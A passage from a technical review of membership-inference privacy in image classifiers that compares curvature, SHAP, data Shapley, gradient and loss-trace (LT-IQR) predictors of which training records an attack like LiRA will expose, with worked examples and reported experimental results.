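where κᵢ is the curvature at the image of a model trained without it and *d*ᵢ is the distance to its nearest neighbour in the training set. An image can thus have a large score if it is far from the others and lies where the loss bends sharply.

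The proof replaces some of Ravikumar and colleagues' assumptions, including those about the nearby record and the limit on the loss, with others about the network and its training. For example, training must reach a small loss and a small gradient on each image, and the weights must stay within fixed limits. The formula still has a constant that can grow in proportion to the size of the training set. Sule and colleagues call the result a plausibility argument and leave open whether the curvature term is the largest.

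They checked it by removing the ten most memorised images from sets of 128 and 1,024 and retraining. For most of training, the curvature of the retrained model at the missing images roughly followed the difference in loss between the two models. Late in training, curvature rose while the loss difference continued in its earlier direction, so the relationship no longer held in heavily overfitted models. The test also required retraining without the images, which a predictor is meant to avoid.

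### Manipulating the scores

People who supply training data can deliberately raise these scores. Some online markets could price data by its influence on a model, which would give sellers a reason to do so. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) tested several ways of altering images while keeping their labels, and measured the effect on the memorisation score and three substitutes for it: input loss curvature, the model's average confidence over training, and Song and Mittal's privacy risk score.

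The most effective method treats an image as a matrix, computes its pseudoinverse (a generalisation of the inverse that exists for every matrix) and rescales the result to valid pixel values. The seller doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of the other data. The altered images generally scored much higher than ordinary ones on all four measures, and usually higher than images from an unrelated dataset. Shifting images slightly towards the decision boundary had almost no effect, even though it reduces the model's confidence margin.

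The altered images also had higher memorisation scores, which means the model did depend on having seen them. The substitute measures were therefore not simply wrong to rank them highly. A contributor who plants enough altered images can still fill the top of an auditor's ranking and push genuine records down the list.

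## SHAP values and data Shapley values

The input gradient measures how a prediction responds to a slight change in a feature. SHAP values divide the credit for one prediction among all the features, based on how the prediction changes when features are missing. Data Shapley values use the same rule to divide a model's accuracy among its training records.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among cooperating players. Let the players join one at a time in a random order, note how much the payoff changes when each one joins, and average over all possible orders. If *N* is the set of players and *f*(*S*) is the payoff to a group *S*, player *i* receives

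φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|!] · [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)], summing over all groups *S* that leave out *i*.

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before player *i*.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, treats the features of a record as the players and the model's output on that record as the payoff. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented the method in 2017. Suppose a model that uses two features outputs 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second and 0.9 with both.

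| Order of joining | First feature adds | Second feature adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Second, then first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two values sum to 0.8, which is the output of 0.9 minus the baseline of 0.1. The values always sum to this difference, because the changes along any one order add up to it.

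Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP software fills the gap with values from a set of background records and averages the outputs. The SHAP values therefore depend on which background records the user chooses. An exact calculation also needs every combination of features. Twenty features have about a million combinations, and a small colour photograph can have 3,072 features. In practice, the software samples combinations or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees.

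SHAP removes features from a record while keeping the model's weights fixed, but it never removes the record from the training set. Suppose that two training records both have an output of 0.9 and the same two SHAP values, 0.55 and 0.25. If the developer had left the first record out of training, the model would have given it an output of 0.88. Leaving out the second would have reduced its output to 0.3. The second record is much more exposed, but the SHAP values don't show this difference.

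### Reducing the values to one score

A record has one SHAP value per feature, so a developer must combine the values into a single number to rank records. Five invented ranking rules order four invented records quite differently. The entropy column measures how evenly the magnitudes of a record's SHAP values are spread across its features, after rescaling them to sum to 1.

| SHAP values | Sum | Largest magnitude | Variance | Euclidean norm | Entropy |
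|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.25) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.023 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| (0.40, 0.40) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| (0.80, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0 |
| (0.45, −0.45) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The last record ranks first by variance, second by norm, third by largest magnitude and last by sum.

The sum of a record's SHAP values gives no information beyond the model's output. If the SHAP values explain the probability of the correct label, they sum to that probability minus a baseline, which is the same for all records of a class. Within a class, ranking records by this sum therefore reverses their ranking by loss. Any new information has to come from how the sum is divided among the features.

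A linear model shows what that information might be. If the score is *w*·*x* + *b* and the software fills in missing features independently of the others, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ),

where *x̄*ᵢ is the feature's average in the background data. The norm of the SHAP values is then a weighted distance from the average record. With weights of 2 and −1 and averages of zero, the records (3, 3) and (1.5, 0) both score 3 above the baseline, but their norms are 6.7 and 3. This gives some reason to expect unusual records to have long SHAP vectors. However, a record that is unusual only in features the model ignores will have a short one, and a record far from the average may still have hundreds of near neighbours.

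Pollock and colleagues include SHAP values among their predictors and describe them as each input's marginal contribution to the prediction. Their definition does not specify how they combined these contributions into the score behind their result. Their stated reason for considering SHAP values is research on attacks that use explanations.

### Attacks that use the variance of an explanation

Some services return an explanation with each prediction. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether this helps an attacker. Their main explanation was the input gradient, which has one entry per feature, as SHAP does. The attacker computes

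Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)², summing over the features *i*,

where φ̄ is the average entry, and calls the record a member if the variance is below a threshold. Members tend to lie further from the decision boundary, so small changes hardly affect their predictions and the entries of their gradients are small.

They ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack worked on shopping records (600 features) and Texas hospital records (6,170 features). It failed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because the variance differed widely between images. Lack of overfitting cannot explain the failure on CIFAR-100, where the models had a training accuracy of 97% and a test accuracy of 29%. It may explain the failure on census records and on a dataset of diabetic patients, where training and test accuracy were nearly equal and even attacks based on the loss did no better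 than guessing.

Experiments on artificial data suggested that the correlation between gradient size and membership also depends on the number of features. There was almost no correlation with up to about 100 features. One appeared between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 features, then weakened as the models began to fail even on their training data.

The variance discards most of the explanation, so Shokri, Strobel and Zick also trained a neural network to recognise members from the whole gradient. It did only slightly better. They then gave the network the gradient, the prediction and the loss together, and it did no better than with the most informative of these alone. They found no evidence that the explanation added anything once the attacker knew the loss, which a developer always knows.

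Shokri, Strobel and Zick did not test SHAP. They did test LIME and SmoothGrad, which like SHAP query the model on altered inputs, and neither gave the attacker an advantage. They suspect that such methods reveal little because the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. The evidence on LIME is thin because only the hospital data allowed a real comparison. LIME takes seconds per record, so they tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records, and in that setting the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data.

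*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) presents stronger versions of the attack, which follow LiRA but replace the model's confidence with the variance or norm of the explanation.

### Using explanations to choose what to change

In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested seven explanation methods, including SHAP, on image classifiers. They first trained an attack network on both the loss and the explanation. On all four datasets, adding SHAP values gave about the same results as using the model's output alone.

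They then used the explanation as a guide to which pixels to alter. Their idea was that a model relies more heavily on the key features of an image it has trained on, so removing those features should lower its confidence more for members than for non-members. The attack has five steps:

1. Train a shadow model on similar data, so that its members and non-members are known.
2. Obtain an explanation for each image and rank the pixels by importance.
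3. Replace a growing share of the pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours, once starting from the most important and once from the least important. Record how far the model's confidence falls each time.
4. Use a statistical test to keep the measurements that best separate the shadow model's members from its non-members.
5. Train an attack network on these measurements, the loss and the class, then apply it to the target model.

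The table shows the share of members that each attack identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%. CINIC-10 is a larger collection of small photographs, and GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four attacks on the output alone | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Loss and SHAP values as inputs | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
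| Altering pixels without an explanation | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Altering pixels in the order given by SHAP | 4.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement came from altering the image and querying the model again, which an attacker can do without any explanation. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, recommends measuring marginal leakage, which is an attack's success with the explanation minus the same attacker's success without it. By this measure, SHAP contributed 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on CINIC-10. These figures are approximate because the version of the attack without explanations altered whole segments of the image instead of individual pixels.

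In another test, the attacker took the explanations from his shadow model instead of the target. With SHAP on CIFAR-100, he identified 2.2% of the members, down from 4.5% with the target's explanations. Liu and colleagues treat this drop as a measure of what accurate explanations reveal. But he could identify 3.9% with no explanation, so part of the drop may be due to misleading guidance about which pixels to alter.

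The method also improved LiRA on CIFAR-10, raising the share of members identified from 7.2% to 8.3% with 256 shadow models and from 1.1% to 2.6% with 16. This comparison does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the additional queries.

Liu and colleagues also compared explanations of the same images from models that had trained on them and models that had not. For SHAP on CIFAR-100, the average similarity was 0.72, where 1 means identical. They interpret this as an effect of membership, but two models trained on different data would probably explain an image somewhat differently even if neither had trained on it. Without a similarity score for two such models, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to membership.

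### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later research has continued to focus on attackers. *TIER* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls Liu and colleagues' attack the state of the art among attacks that use explanations. *DeepLeak* (2026) extends the tests to 15 explanation methods. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it measured up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier explanation-based attacks. It also found that properties of an explanation, such as how sensitive it is and how few features it highlights, predicted leakage better than which method was used.

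*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) tests SHAP values directly as a membership signal. The attacker trains a classifier on 40 TreeSHAP values per record, together with their norm, variance and largest magnitude. The experiment uses 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members of the target model's training set and holds back 1,200 of these records for testing. This is a worst case because the attacker trains on the target's own members. About 600 of the test records are non-members, so a single false positive is a rate of 0.17%, and the test is too small to measure success at the 0.1% false-positive rate that studies of LiRA use.

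*Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) proposes an entropy-based attack, on the assumption that memorised records have SHAP values concentrated on a few features and therefore have low entropy. This attack and the variance attack can give opposite results. In the table of invented records, the vector (0.80, 0) has a lower entropy but a higher variance than (0.40, 0.40), so the entropy attack would pick the first as a member and the variance attack would pick the second. A developer who wants to use one of these rules would have to find out which, if either, is right for her model.

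Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, report that all seven explanation methods they attacked, including SHAP, reveal membership. They chose methods whose output contains actual values from the training data. One common SHAP plot, for instance, shows a feature's value and its SHAP value for every record in a dataset. If that dataset is the training set, the plot discloses members' data whether or not the model memorised it, so the leak is not evidence of which records the model itself exposes.

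### Why an attacker's gain does not provide a ranking

These experiments test whether explanations help an attacker tell members from non-members. Explanations that do may still not help a developer tell exposed members from safe ones.

Suppose 20% of records are rare and the rest are typical. The variance of the explanation is 1 for all members and typical non-members, and 10 for rare non-members. An attacker who calls a record a non-member when the variance exceeds 5 is right about all the members and 20% of the non-members. If half of the candidates are members, the attack's accuracy is 60%, so the explanations leak membership. But the developer cannot use the variance to find the rare members, because it is the same for every member.

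Liu and colleagues' attack uses SHAP values only to choose the order in which it alters pixels, then infers membership from the resulting falls in confidence. A developer could measure these falls for each training record without shadow models, and might learn something that the loss does not show. Liu and colleagues found that even among images with a loss below 0.01, average confidence fell differently for members and non-members. However, that experiment used Grad-CAM, another explanation method, instead of SHAP, and did not compare members with one another.

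Oksuz and colleagues note that outliers and difficult records have repeatedly leaked more in attacks that use explanations. Other attacks show the same pattern. However, SHAP values do not necessarily identify the outliers. When Pollock and colleagues ranked members by SHAP values and checked the ranking against LiRA, only 13% of the top 250 records for their main CIFAR-10 model were vulnerable.

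### Data Shapley values

For a data Shapley value, the players are the training records and the payoff *U*(*S*) is the test accuracy of a model trained on the set *S*. With *n* training records, record *i* receives

φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*U*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *U*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|), summing over all sets *S* that leave out *i*,

where C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size. This is Shapley's formula with the factorials rearranged.

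Suppose a model has a test accuracy of 0.1 without training, 0.5 after training on one record, 0.2 after training on another and 0.9 after training on both. The records' data Shapley values are then 0.55 and 0.25. The numbers and arithmetic are the same as for the two-feature model, but each accuracy now describes a model trained on a different set of records. Unlike SHAP values, data Shapley values therefore compare training with a record to training without it.

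The data Shapley value is based on how well the model does on test records, whereas the memorisation score is based on whether the model gets the record itself right. The data Shapley value also averages over training sets of every size. Suppose that two identical records each raise accuracy from 0.1 to 0.5 alone, and that both together also give 0.5. Each has a data Shapley value of 0.2, although removing either one from the full set leaves accuracy at 0.5.

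### SHAPr

Duddu and colleagues proposed data Shapley values as a predictor of membership risk, under the name SHAPr. They conjecture that a record's contribution to accuracy can stand in for how far the model has memorised it. Computing the exact values would mean training a model on every possible subset, so they use an existing shortcut that replaces the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier:

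1. Run all the training records and one test record through the trained network and keep the outputs.
2. Sort the training records by how close their outputs are to the test record's output.
3. Define the payoff for a set of training records as the number of its *K* nearest records that have the test record's label, divided by *K*. Duddu and colleagues use *K* = 5.
4. Give the farthest record a value of 1/*n* if its label matches the test record's, and 0 otherwise.
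5. Work inwards. If *m*ᵢ is 1 when the *i*-th nearest record has the right label and 0 when it does not, then φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + [(*m*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ₊₁) / *K*] · min(*K*, *i*) / *i*.
6. Repeat for every test record and add up each training record's values.

In an example with three training records and *K* = 1, the nearest and farthest records have the right label and the middle one does not. The farthest receives 1/3. The middle one receives 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, because it can displace a record with the right label. The nearest receives −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values sum to 1, the payoff for the full set.

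This took from about 2 minutes for 1,000 location records to 92 minutes for 10,000 Texas hospital records. On a set of 100 records, it was about 100 times as fast as retraining the network without each record in turn.

However, this shortcut may miss memorised records, because it leaves records out of only the nearest-neighbour classifier, and the network that produced the outputs had already trained on all of them. If the network has memorised a mislabelled photograph, its output for that photograph resembles its output for ordinary examples of the wrong class. The nearest-neighbour classifier may then treat the photograph as an ordinary example. Feldman and Zhang missed the memorised records for a similar reason when they tried to save computation by retraining only the last layer.

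### The ten-dataset test

Duddu and colleagues tested SHAPr on ten datasets, including shopping, hospital, credit and census records, handwritten digits and photographs of flowers. They counted every record with a SHAPr score above zero as vulnerable and compared these records with the members that an attack identified. For the attack based on modified entropy, SHAPr's F1 score was above 0.8 on every dataset, although Song and Mittal's privacy risk score did better on most of them. For LiRA, SHAPr's F1 ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 and was higher than the privacy risk score's on all ten datasets. On the census data, SHAPr's F1 was 0.76 and the privacy risk score's was 0.16.

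SHAPr's advantage comes largely from marking many more records as vulnerable. Its recall against LiRA was between 0.89 and 1.00. On the credit data, it had a recall of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.64, which implies a precision of about 47%. If LiRA identified 47% of the members, marking every record as vulnerable would give the same F1. Duddu and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision because missing an exposed record is worse than protecting a safe one. Their argument is reasonable when a developer can protect almost every record, but in that case the developer doesn't need a predictor.

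They also compared SHAPr with influence functions, which estimate how a training record affects the loss on test records. Against the entropy attack, influence functions had a recall between 0.48 and 0.51 on five of the ten datasets, much lower than SHAPr's. Marking a random half of the records would give an expected recall of 0.50, so this comparison too may mainly reflect how many records each method marks.

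None of these tests shows whether the records with the highest scores are the most exposed, because they only separate scores above zero from the rest. They also don't set a low false positive rate for the attack. Conti and colleagues did compare rankings, and found almost no overlap between the records that data Shapley values picked out and those most vulnerable to their attacks. SHAPr may be more useful for comparing groups. On census, credit and medical data, Duddu and colleagues compared groups defined by sex or race, and found higher average scores for the groups on which the entropy attack was more accurate.

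### Memorised records that do not improve accuracy

The conjecture behind SHAPr has some support from Feldman's theory that memorising a rare example helps because similar cases will appear later. Suppose 50,000 training records raise accuracy on 10,000 test images from 10% to 90%. The average record then contributes 0.0016 percentage points. If the training and test sets each contain only one photograph of the same rare bird species, the training photograph contributes nearly 0.01 points, about six times the average.

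But if the test set has no bird of that species, the same photograph contributes almost nothing. This will be true of most such photographs, because a species that appears once in 50,000 records will appear 0.2 times, on average, in a test set of 10,000. The model memorises the photograph in either case, and an attacker can detect it equally well, but its data Shapley value depends on which test images the developer happened to collect.

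A memorised record can have a negative value. Duddu and colleagues discuss backdoors, which are training records that someone has altered or mislabelled so that the model gives a chosen answer to certain inputs. A backdoor works only if the model memorises it, but it tends to lower accuracy and so receives a low score. They do not consider this a problem, because a developer knows about any backdoors she planted and owes no protection to records an attacker planted.

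That answer does not cover honest mistakes. If a hospital enters the wrong diagnosis for a patient, the model may have to memorise the record to fit it, and learning the wrong diagnosis makes predictions for similar patients worse. Duddu and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign of low risk, reasoning that the model has not learned the record well and its loss remains high. This holds for outliers that the model never fits, but LiRA most easily finds the outliers that it does fit. The patient with the wrong diagnosis would be near the bottom of the developer's list even if the model had memorised the record.

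## The metrics compared, and the loss history as a rival

Loss, confidence margin, gradient norms and SHAP values can be compared fairly only on the same models and against the same attacks. In *Is My Data Safe?*, Leemann, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024) tested more than 20 predictors against three recent attacks, on vision and language models with up to 53 million parameters. They concluded that a developer can efficiently predict which records are vulnerable.

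One of the three attacks, GLiR, uses the direction of a record's gradient. It showed some potential to outperform the others, but it mostly exposed the same records as loss-based attacks. A developer who has found the records most exposed to loss-based attacks has therefore probably found most of the records exposed to an attacker who has the model's weights.

Pollock and colleagues say that final loss was the best of these predictors when judged by correlation over many records. Their own experiments test how well final loss and the other metrics find the few most vulnerable records.

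### Five metrics against LiRA

Pollock and colleagues trained WideResNet28-2, a 28-layer image network, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. LiRA, using 256 shadow models, exposed 2,435 of these members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a base rate of 9.7%. The researchers then ranked the members by each predictor and checked the top 1%, or 250 records.

| Ranking | Precision in the top 250 | Multiple of the base rate |
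|---|---|---|
| Loss, highest first | 21% | 2.2 |
| Confidence margin | 20% | 2.1 |
| Parameter gradient norm | 20% | 2.1 |
| Input gradient norm | 20% | 2.1 |
| SHAP values | 13% | 1.3 |
| Loss, lowest first | 11% | 1.1 |

The loss, the margin and the two gradient norms are almost equally good at predicting which records an attack will expose. The algebra suggests they should be, since all four depend mainly on how much probability the model assigns to the wrong labels. A developer would learn little more from computing several of them than from computing one.

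All four metrics predict better than chance, but not well enough to be of much use. If a developer protected the 250 records with the highest losses, about 52 of those would be vulnerable, and 98% of all vulnerable records would remain unprotected.

Ranking records from lowest loss to highest, as a loss-threshold attack does, is barely better at finding vulnerable records than picking at random. In the first version of the paper, where LiRA exposed only 4.6% of the members, the same ranking did far worse than chance, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the records selected were vulnerable. Members with a very low loss were less likely than average to be exposed in that experiment, although an attacker would have taken the low loss as evidence of membership.

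### The same metrics on other models

Base rates differed widely between Pollock and colleagues' experiments. The WideResNet40-4 in the next table is a deeper and wider version of the same network.

| Dataset and network | Base rate | Precision of loss | Precision of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28-2 | 9.7% | 21% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40-4 | 8.6% | 11% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-2 | 23.9% | 27% | 18% |

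Loss has its highest precision on CIFAR-100 but is least useful there. About 60 of 250 CIFAR-100 members picked at random would be vulnerable, compared with 67 or 68 of 250 picked by loss, and a random selection would match loss about one time in seven. SHAP values do worse than random selection on CIFAR-100. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, SHAP values beat loss, although neither reaches twice the base rate. A developer could not have known in advance which of the two to prefer.

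Pollock and colleagues also computed Spearman's rank correlation between each predictor and LiRA over all members. CINIC-10, the larger collection of small photographs mentioned earlier, had 45,000 members in this experiment. ResNet-20 is a small image network.

| Dataset and network | Loss | Margin | Parameter gradient | Input gradient | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
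| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28-2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40-4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| CINIC-10, WideResNet28-2 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Final loss has the highest correlation only for ResNet-20. For the other models, the input gradient norm has a slightly higher correlation, so Leemann and colleagues' ranking of the predictors does not hold for every model.

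On CIFAR-10, the correlation for loss falls from 0.33 to 0.16 to 0.01 as the network grows. This is probably because a larger network fits its training set more completely, so the losses of memorised outliers end up close to those of ordinary records and the remaining differences are mostly noise. If so, final loss will be least informative for the models that memorise most. The correlation for the input gradient norm falls less, perhaps because the norm also reflects how sharply the network's output changes around each record.

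Rank correlation can also mislead on CIFAR-100. Loss has a higher correlation there than on CIFAR-10 with the same network, but in the top 1% it is barely better than chance.

### The loss trace

The final loss is the last entry in a longer series. If a developer saves each record's loss after every epoch, or pass through the training data, she has its loss trace:

ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓ_S,

where *S* is the number of epochs. The trace contains some of the information that shadow models would otherwise supply. A record that resembles many others becomes easy as soon as the model has learned the general pattern, so its loss falls early. A record that resembles few others keeps a high loss until the model learns that particular example. The early part of the trace is thus a rough substitute for the loss of a model trained without the record.

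Pollock and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of frogs. The loss on a typical frog dropped quickly and stayed low. The loss on an unusually coloured frog fluctuated and remained fairly high until around epoch 70 of 100, when the model memorised the photograph. By the end of training, the two losses were equally small.

They also tested the idea on groups of records in the first version of their experiment. They chose 200 members whose losses were still high at epoch 11, when the model had learned to generalise but had memorised little. Of the 100 whose losses were near zero by the end of training, 29% were vulnerable to LiRA, compared with 12% of the 100 whose losses were still fairly high and about 5% of all members.

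Both groups of outliers were therefore more exposed than average, but among records that started out hard, those with a low final loss were more likely to be exposed. As in the invented training set with three groups of records, ranking by final loss would not put the most exposed group first, whether the ranking started from the highest loss or the lowest.

### The interquartile range of a trace

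Pollock and colleagues reduce each trace to one number, the loss trace interquartile range (LT-IQR):

1. Save the record's loss after every epoch.
2. Sort these losses from lowest to highest, ignoring the order in which they occurred.
3. Find the first quartile, which has a quarter of the losses below it, and the third quartile, which has three quarters below it.
4. Subtract the first quartile from the third.

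The score is high if the record's loss was high for a good part of training and low for another good part. Three invented loss traces, each covering nine epochs, show how the score differs from simpler measures. With nine losses, the quartiles are the third lowest and the third highest.

| Record | Loss after each epoch | Quartiles | LT-IQR | Final loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
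| Unusual, memorised late | 2.8, 2.5, 2.6, 2.1, 2.2, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.02 | 0.40, 2.50 | 2.10 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Never fitted | 2.9, 2.7, 2.8, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 | 2.30, 2.70 | 0.40 | 2.10 | 2.50 |

The record that the model never fitted ranks first on both final loss and mean loss, while the memorised record ranks first on LT-IQR by a wide margin.

### How well LT-IQR predicts LiRA

On the main CIFAR-10 model, 92% of the 250 records with the highest LT-IQR were vulnerable, compared with 21% when records were ranked by final loss. The other experiments gave similar results.

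| Dataset and network | Base rate | Precision in the top 1% | Multiple of the base rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 5.4% | 79% | 14.7 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28-2 | 9.7% | 92% | 9.4 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40-4 | 8.6% | 91% | 10.6 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-2 | 23.9% | 97% | 4.1 | 0.75 |
| CINIC-10, WideResNet28-2 | 12.8% | 94% | 7.3 | 0.69 |

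The multiple is smallest on CIFAR-100 only because even a perfect ranking could not exceed 4.2 there. On CIFAR-10, the correlation rises with network size, while the correlation for final loss falls.

The list stays useful well past the first 250 records. On the main CIFAR-10 model, 60% of the top 2,500 records were vulnerable, and these made up 61% of all vulnerable records. Protecting the top 5,000, a fifth of the data, would cover 86% of the vulnerable records, but only 42% of the protected records would have needed it.

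The 92% precision is not directly comparable with Jebreel and colleagues' finding that two full LiRA runs share only 66% of their top 500 records. Jebreel and colleagues compared two lists of equal length, while a record on the LT-IQR list counts as a success if it is anywhere among 2,435 vulnerable ones, whether LiRA ranks it 10th or 2,000th.

In the first version of the paper, LT-IQR had a precision of 61%. LiRA exposed 1,153 of the 25,000 members in that experiment, fewer than half as many as in the later one, so the base rate was lower. LT-IQR's precision was 13 times chance in the earlier experiment and 9.4 times chance in the later one. The rise from 61% to 92% is therefore not evidence that the method improved.

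That version also compared LT-IQR with Attack R, which used 128 reference models. LiRA and Attack R shared 551 of their top 1,000 records, compared with 40 expected by chance. Measured against LiRA, Attack R's top 250 records had a precision of 62%, almost the same as LT-IQR's 61%. The reference models made more difference among the top 1,250 records, where Attack R had a precision of 57% and LT-IQR 42%. Pollock and colleagues report that in the later experiments LT-IQR outperformed attacks that use only a few shadow models.

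### Other ways to summarise a trace

The first version of the paper tested several alternatives on the same traces, with a base rate of 4.6%.

| Summary of the trace | Precision in the top 250 | Precision in the top 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 8% | 12% |
| Loss at epoch 11 minus final loss | 9% | 7% |
| The same difference, divided by the loss at epoch 11 | 14% | 12% |
| Mean loss | 36% | 36% |
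| LT-IQR | 61% | 42% |

The difference between the early and the final loss does little better than the final loss alone, even though it looks like the most direct measure of what the model learned about a record. Pollock and colleagues attribute this to noise, because a record's loss can change a lot from one epoch to the next and the difference depends on just two readings. An ordinary record with an unusually high loss at epoch 11 gets a high score. The quartiles depend on the whole trace, so one such epoch hardly changes them.

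The choice of quartiles is not critical. Pollock and colleagues tried lower quantiles from 0 to 0.5 and upper quantiles from 0.5 to 1. Precision was best near 0.3 and 0.7, changed little around those values, and dropped towards the extremes.

Because the formula ignores the order of the losses, it can miss a record that the model memorises late in training. Suppose a record's loss is 2.5 for the first 80 of 100 epochs and 0.02 for the last 20. Both quartiles are 2.5, so its LT-IQR is zero, although the model has memorised it. The oddly coloured frog's LT-IQR was not zero because the model learned it at about epoch 70, so its loss was low for slightly more than a quarter of the epochs.

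Training for longer causes the opposite problem. Suppose the model memorises a record at epoch 70 and the developer continues to epoch 300. The loss is low in 230 of the 300 epochs, or 77%, so both quartiles are low and the score is again close to zero, but an attacker may find the record as easily as before. A developer who trains for an unusual number of epochs, or lowers the learning rate very late, should check when the losses fall before trusting the standard quartiles.

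### Records that several models expose

Pollock and colleagues repeated the comparison with a definition of vulnerability that depends less on chance. They trained up to ten target models that differed only in their random seeds, ran LiRA on each, and counted a record as vulnerable if LiRA exposed it in a given share of the models. The number of vulnerable records in the table is an approximation derived from their precision and recall figures.

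| Share of models that must expose the record | Vulnerable records | Loss | Margin | Parameter gradient | Input gradient | SHAP values | LT-IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2,550 (10%) | 38% | 37% | 38% | 39% | 14% | 96% |
| 80% | 1,800 (7%) | 28% | 27% | 28% | 28% | 10% | 90% |
| All | 1,070 (4%) | 15% | 16% | 15% | 16% | 5% | 77% |

Counting a record as exposed only if it is exposed in at least half of the models barely changes the base rate, but it raises the precision of loss from 21% to 38%. Loss is evidently better at finding records that training usually exposes than records that one particular model exposes.

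This is probably because a high final loss can mark a vulnerable type of record but also makes LiRA less likely to flag that record on that model. Some of the records with the highest losses are outliers that this run happened to fit badly and that most other runs would fit well. They count as errors under the single-model definition but as successes under the agreement-based one.

The same thing may explain why LT-IQR gave fairly high scores to many of the members that LiRA ranked lowest. Pollock and colleagues suspect that these are difficult records that LiRA confidently misclassified as non-members. LiRA can be that confident only if a record's "in" and "out" curves lie far apart. This separation also makes the record easy to detect when the model fits it, so it may be safe in the released model but exposed in the next one.

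The results in this table are more relevant to a developer who intends to retrain. Loss does better here than in the single-model test, finding vulnerable records at three to four times the base rate, but LT-IQR still finds more than twice as many as loss in its top 250. SHAP values barely improve.

### When training clips the gradients

Pollock and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 models by the differentially private method, with the gradient limit *C* set to 1, 3 or 10 and three levels of noise, including none. A little noise, or a limit of 1, made LiRA barely better than guessing, so these models had too few vulnerable records for a test. The comparison therefore uses only the models trained without noise and with *C* = 3 or *C* = 10, which have no privacy guarantee.

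Pollock and colleagues ran LiRA with only 16 shadow models and set its false positive rate at 1%. They checked the top 5% of each ranking, or 1,250 records. Their figures imply base rates of about 7% and 3.5%.

| Predictor | Precision, *C* = 10 | Precision, *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 12% | 1% |
| Confidence margin | 14% | 5% |
| Parameter gradient norm | 12% | 2% |
| Input gradient norm | 11% | 3% |
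| SHAP values | 13% | 7% |
| LT-IQR | 37% | 15% |

With the stricter clipping limit, the records with the highest losses were safer than average. Clipping restricts how much a single record can change the weights, so the model probably never fitted many of its outliers. Their losses stayed high, and would have been about as high if the model had not been trained on them.

LT-IQR remains the best predictor, with precision about four times the base rate for *C* = 3, but 85% of the records it lists are false positives. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because no predictor could find the records that LiRA flags by chance. LiRA wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and if it flags members by chance at a similar rate, chance accounts for more than a quarter of the "vulnerable" records in the *C* = 3 model.

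### Cost and limits

Training software computes every record's loss before averaging over the batch, so a developer only has to save the individual values. For 25,000 records and 100 epochs, that is 2.5 million numbers, or about 10 megabytes. On an A100 processor, Pollock and colleagues measured 20.9 seconds per epoch without saving the losses and 21.1 seconds when saving them, a difference within normal variation.

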